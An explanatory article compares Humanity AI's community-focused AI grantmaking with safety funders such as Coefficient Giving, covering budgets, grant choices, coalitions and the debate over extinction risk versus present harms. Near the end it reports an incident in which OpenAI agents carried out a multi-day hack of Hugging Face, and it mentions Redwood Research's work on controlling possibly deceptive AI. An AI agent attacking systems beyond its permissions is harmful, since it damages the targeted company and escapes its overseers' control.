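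Coefficient Giving, the largest safety-focused funder, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, starts from those missing cases. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* lists misuse, accidents and loss of control among the serious risks, and a main aim is to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. Coefficient Giving also sees a strong possibility that AI will soon outperform humans in nearly all cognitive domains.

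Much of the disagreement over priorities stems from different views of that forecast. If AI overtakes people at almost everything within a few years, a two-year programme of library events looks too slow. If change comes more gradually, through the decisions of employers, banks and school boards, a funder can do some good by influencing those decisions.

Some philosophers reject this split. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic harms and other harms. On that view, the lending model is also a safety problem and Humanity AI is a safety funder, though the broader definition wouldn't change what either side funds.

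### How do the budgets compare?

Safety-focused funders now give far more than Humanity AI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million in AI safety commitments in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Only rough estimates are available for other funders, mainly Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances; and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

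| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Its own count of commitments |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Estimate that doubles the first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None for safety | $250 million | Estimate; includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Estimate |
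| Humanity AI | Launched in October | $100 million | Yearly average of a pledge |

The four safety budgets for 2026 total about $1.6 billion, 16 times Humanity AI's yearly average. That ratio is too high in some ways. The total probably counts some money twice, because safety-focused funders sometimes give to or through one another. Coefficient also seems to count multi-year grants in full when it commits the money.

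Other errors could have the opposite effect, making Coefficient's spending look too small relative to Humanity AI's. Coefficient's figures cover technical safety, security and field-building, so they may leave out some policy grants. An outside count of its published grants comes to about $400 million for 2025. Humanity AI's $100 million a year is an average of what its members pledged, and may include grants they would have made anyway.

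The gap remains large even after these corrections. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, equal to 70 percent of the Humanity AI members' five-year pledge. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. That grant is almost 20 times what Humanity AI's pooled fund has awarded to named recipients.

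The funding gap between Humanity AI and Coefficient Giving has widened recently. Humanity AI's yearly average is about 60 percent of what Coefficient committed in 2024, but no more than 10 percent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. The gap may keep growing, because Coefficient is preparing for many new donors.

### Who chooses, and who gets paid?

Coefficient leaves most decisions to its own specialists. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for him to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Humanity AI's open call apparently still had no winners about six weeks after it closed.

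Most of Coefficient's money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025, Coefficient more than doubled the funding it directed from other donors, to over $200 million, but a very small group still decides what much of the field can do. At Humanity AI, ten foundations share that kind of power, which is better, though the public still has no vote.

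The funders also think differently about failure. EA Funds is launching a Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects, mainly in technical safety and governance. It expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few big successes to make up for the rest. Humanity AI gave ten organisations $500,000 each, which makes more sense if the goal is to strengthen a group of organisations that depend on one another.

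Humanity AI and funders focused on AI safety also pay for different work. The table roughly groups Humanity AI's $18.1 million in named grants by main activity.

| Main activity | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policy research, advocacy and expert discussion | $11.5 million | 64% |
| Public engagement and community work | $4.1 million | 23% |
| Journalism | $1.5 million | 8% |
| Building technology | $0.5 million | 3% |
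| Art and memory | $0.5 million | 3% |

Coefficient has not published a matching breakdown, but the grants it highlighted are mostly technical. Besides Resolution and Tsimerman's institute, they include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be deceptive. Another $68 million over three years goes to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

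Coefficient also funds policy work. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from its last year as Open Philanthropy, invited proposals in six areas of AI governance, including law, international governance and the policies of leading AI companies, but not community organising. The two sides overlap most in policy research, since Humanity AI barely funds technical research and Coefficient shows little interest in organising workers or parents.

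Two grant rounds from autumn 2026 allow a fairer comparison, because they were the same size and closed two days apart. In one, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation worked with Macroscopic Ventures, another safety-focused funder, to offer about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe.

| | Humanity AI | Astralis |
|---|---|---|
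| Total | $10 million | About $10 million |
| Size of grants | $75,000 to $1 million | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million |
| Deadline | 21 October | 23 October |
| Who the funder wanted | US communities affected by AI | Researchers, writers, builders and conveners |
| Who should gain influence | Workers, artists, students and teachers | A wider range of democratic countries |

Both funders think too few people control AI. Astralis wants more governments involved, and hopes to reach them through experts. Humanity AI wants the communities that live with the technology to set the agenda, and its director, Beth Goldberg, said it was open to a better future "with AI or without it". A researcher who writes well about chip supply chains could win money from Astralis, but not from Humanity AI unless a community led the project.

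### Where do the two sides work together?

Packard is the clearest financial link. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists it as a supporter of a research fund worth more than $10 million, alongside Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The four companies founded the forum, which is an industry body. Its fund pays for independent research on the public safety risks of advanced models and for standard ways for outsiders to test them.

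The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023, shortly before Packard joined that year's White House pledge on public-interest AI. Packard evidently saw no conflict between the fund and the pledge. Some of its partners in Humanity AI might see one, because the coalition's founders object to AI companies having so much influence, and those companies help the fund pay for research into their own products.

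MacArthur has funded safety work less directly. MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* records a $750,000 grant to Partnership on AI in 2025, lasting just over three years. One of that group's five programmes is called Safety Critical AI and another covers labor and the economy, so the organisation can serve both agendas. It also wants its work on AI agents to advance regulation, a goal many safety advocates share.

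It is less clear whether Humanity AI and Coefficient fund any of the same organisations. A web search found no Coefficient grant to Partnership on AI or the Center for Democracy and Technology, the two most likely candidates. But Coefficient has made more than 570 grants in its AI programme, so a search could easily miss one.

Omidyar Network has gone furthest in forming alliances. It is the only Humanity AI member on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations that want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its warnings about extreme risks from AI, also has a seat. The other three seats belong to the research institute Mila, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact.

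The alliance also plans to coordinate state, federal and international policy work, test campaign messages, and design AI systems that are both open and safe. Omidyar Network belongs to two coalitions that have much the same complaint about corporate power, but only one gives a leading role to people who worry about extinction.

Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI*, from March 2026, brought together an even wider group. Its supporters include Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network, the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. In polling on the principles, 83 percent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. The wording helps explain the broad support, since a union organiser can read it as a demand that workers have a say over their employer's software, and Russell as a warning about machines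 that people cannot switch off.

Other grantees have chosen different allies. The AI Now Institute published a joint statement signed mostly by climate, civil rights and consumer groups, including Friends of the Earth, Color Of Change and the Consumer Federation of America. The Distributed AI Research Institute and Data & Society also signed it. Although Omidyar Network works with the Future of Life Institute, the organisations it funds may not want to.

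### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

People at some of Humanity AI's grantees have argued for years that focusing on hypothetical dangers from AI draws attention away from present harms. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and three co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers. People at AI Now have made a similar argument about talk of extinction.

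The journal *Nature* took the same side that year in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk responded in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them, and argued that addressing them together would avoid inefficient specialisation.

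Three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total provide decent evidence of how the warnings affect ordinary readers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then compared how worried each group was. The warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms, according to a summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

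That counts against the simplest version of the complaint. But reading headlines in a survey is much less exposure than years of news coverage, and it is easier for a person to worry about two problems than for a legislature to pass bills on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

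*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the political version largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because attention to immediate harms could have grown even faster without the competition, and nobody can observe whether it would have.

Humanity AI's ten foundations pledged $500 million in the same year that Coefficient doubled its safety commitments, which is slight evidence against crowding out in philanthropy. Coefficient's donors also probably would not have funded tenants' groups or union training if they had never heard of extinction risk. Competition for legislators' time and skilled staff seems a more serious worry, and the experiments did not measure it.

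Safety advocates also say that catastrophic risk is neglected, which is one of Coefficient Giving's criteria for choosing problems. Given the budgets, that claim is harder to support in comparison with Humanity AI than it was in 2024. It is stronger in comparison with the AI industry, which spends far more on making AI powerful than anyone spends on making it safe.

Events have also made present and future harms harder to separate. Coefficient mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate it independently. Loss of control used to be the standard example of a hypothetical risk, but critics can no longer dismiss it as hypothetical.

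The two causes could share some remedies. A law that gave independent testers access to AI models would help a civil rights group look for bias and a safety lab look for dangerous abilities. Whistleblower protections would also help both. The tests differ, though, so funding one kind would not automatically fund the other.

Humanity AI and funders focused on AI safety are likely to clash over open-weight models, which Humanity AI favoured in its open call. Many safety advocates worry about the most capable of these models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall copies. A small model that helps a library sort its archive is not dangerous, so the conflict may have no practical effect on most of Humanity AI's grantees. It would have one if the coalition lobbied for open release of the most powerful systems.

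### The OpenAI Foundation's community fund

The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend heavily on safety, but it also funds many of the same kinds of organisation as Humanity AI. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits on 1 October, through the second round of the foundation's People-First AI Fund. The first round, launched in 2025, was also worth $50 million.

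The 2026 grants averaged about $307,000 and went to organisations in 35 states and Washington, D.C. In this one round, the foundation gave six times as much money as Humanity AI's pool has given to named recipients so far, and funded more than 13 times as many groups.

The fund supports community services, local arts and local journalism. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance is testing AI tools for client intake and multilingual material. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable. Rural Opportunity Institute, which uses AI for office work, helped partner schools triple the number of students who receive mental health services, though the foundation did not say how much of the increase was due to AI.

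These projects mostly help nonprofits use AI, whereas Humanity AI wants communities to decide whether and how AI is used. Some projects could still satisfy both funders. For example, JustFix, a New York group, is exploring AI tools to help renters understand their rent records and deal with eviction, with renters and organisers shaping the work.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants are unrestricted, and recipients can choose any company's product or none, which is a real safeguard against using charity to sell ChatGPT. But the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, and a nonprofit that hopes for another grant has a reason to hesitate before campaigning against the company. Humanity AI's grantees are freer to campaign against OpenAI, but there are far fewer of them.
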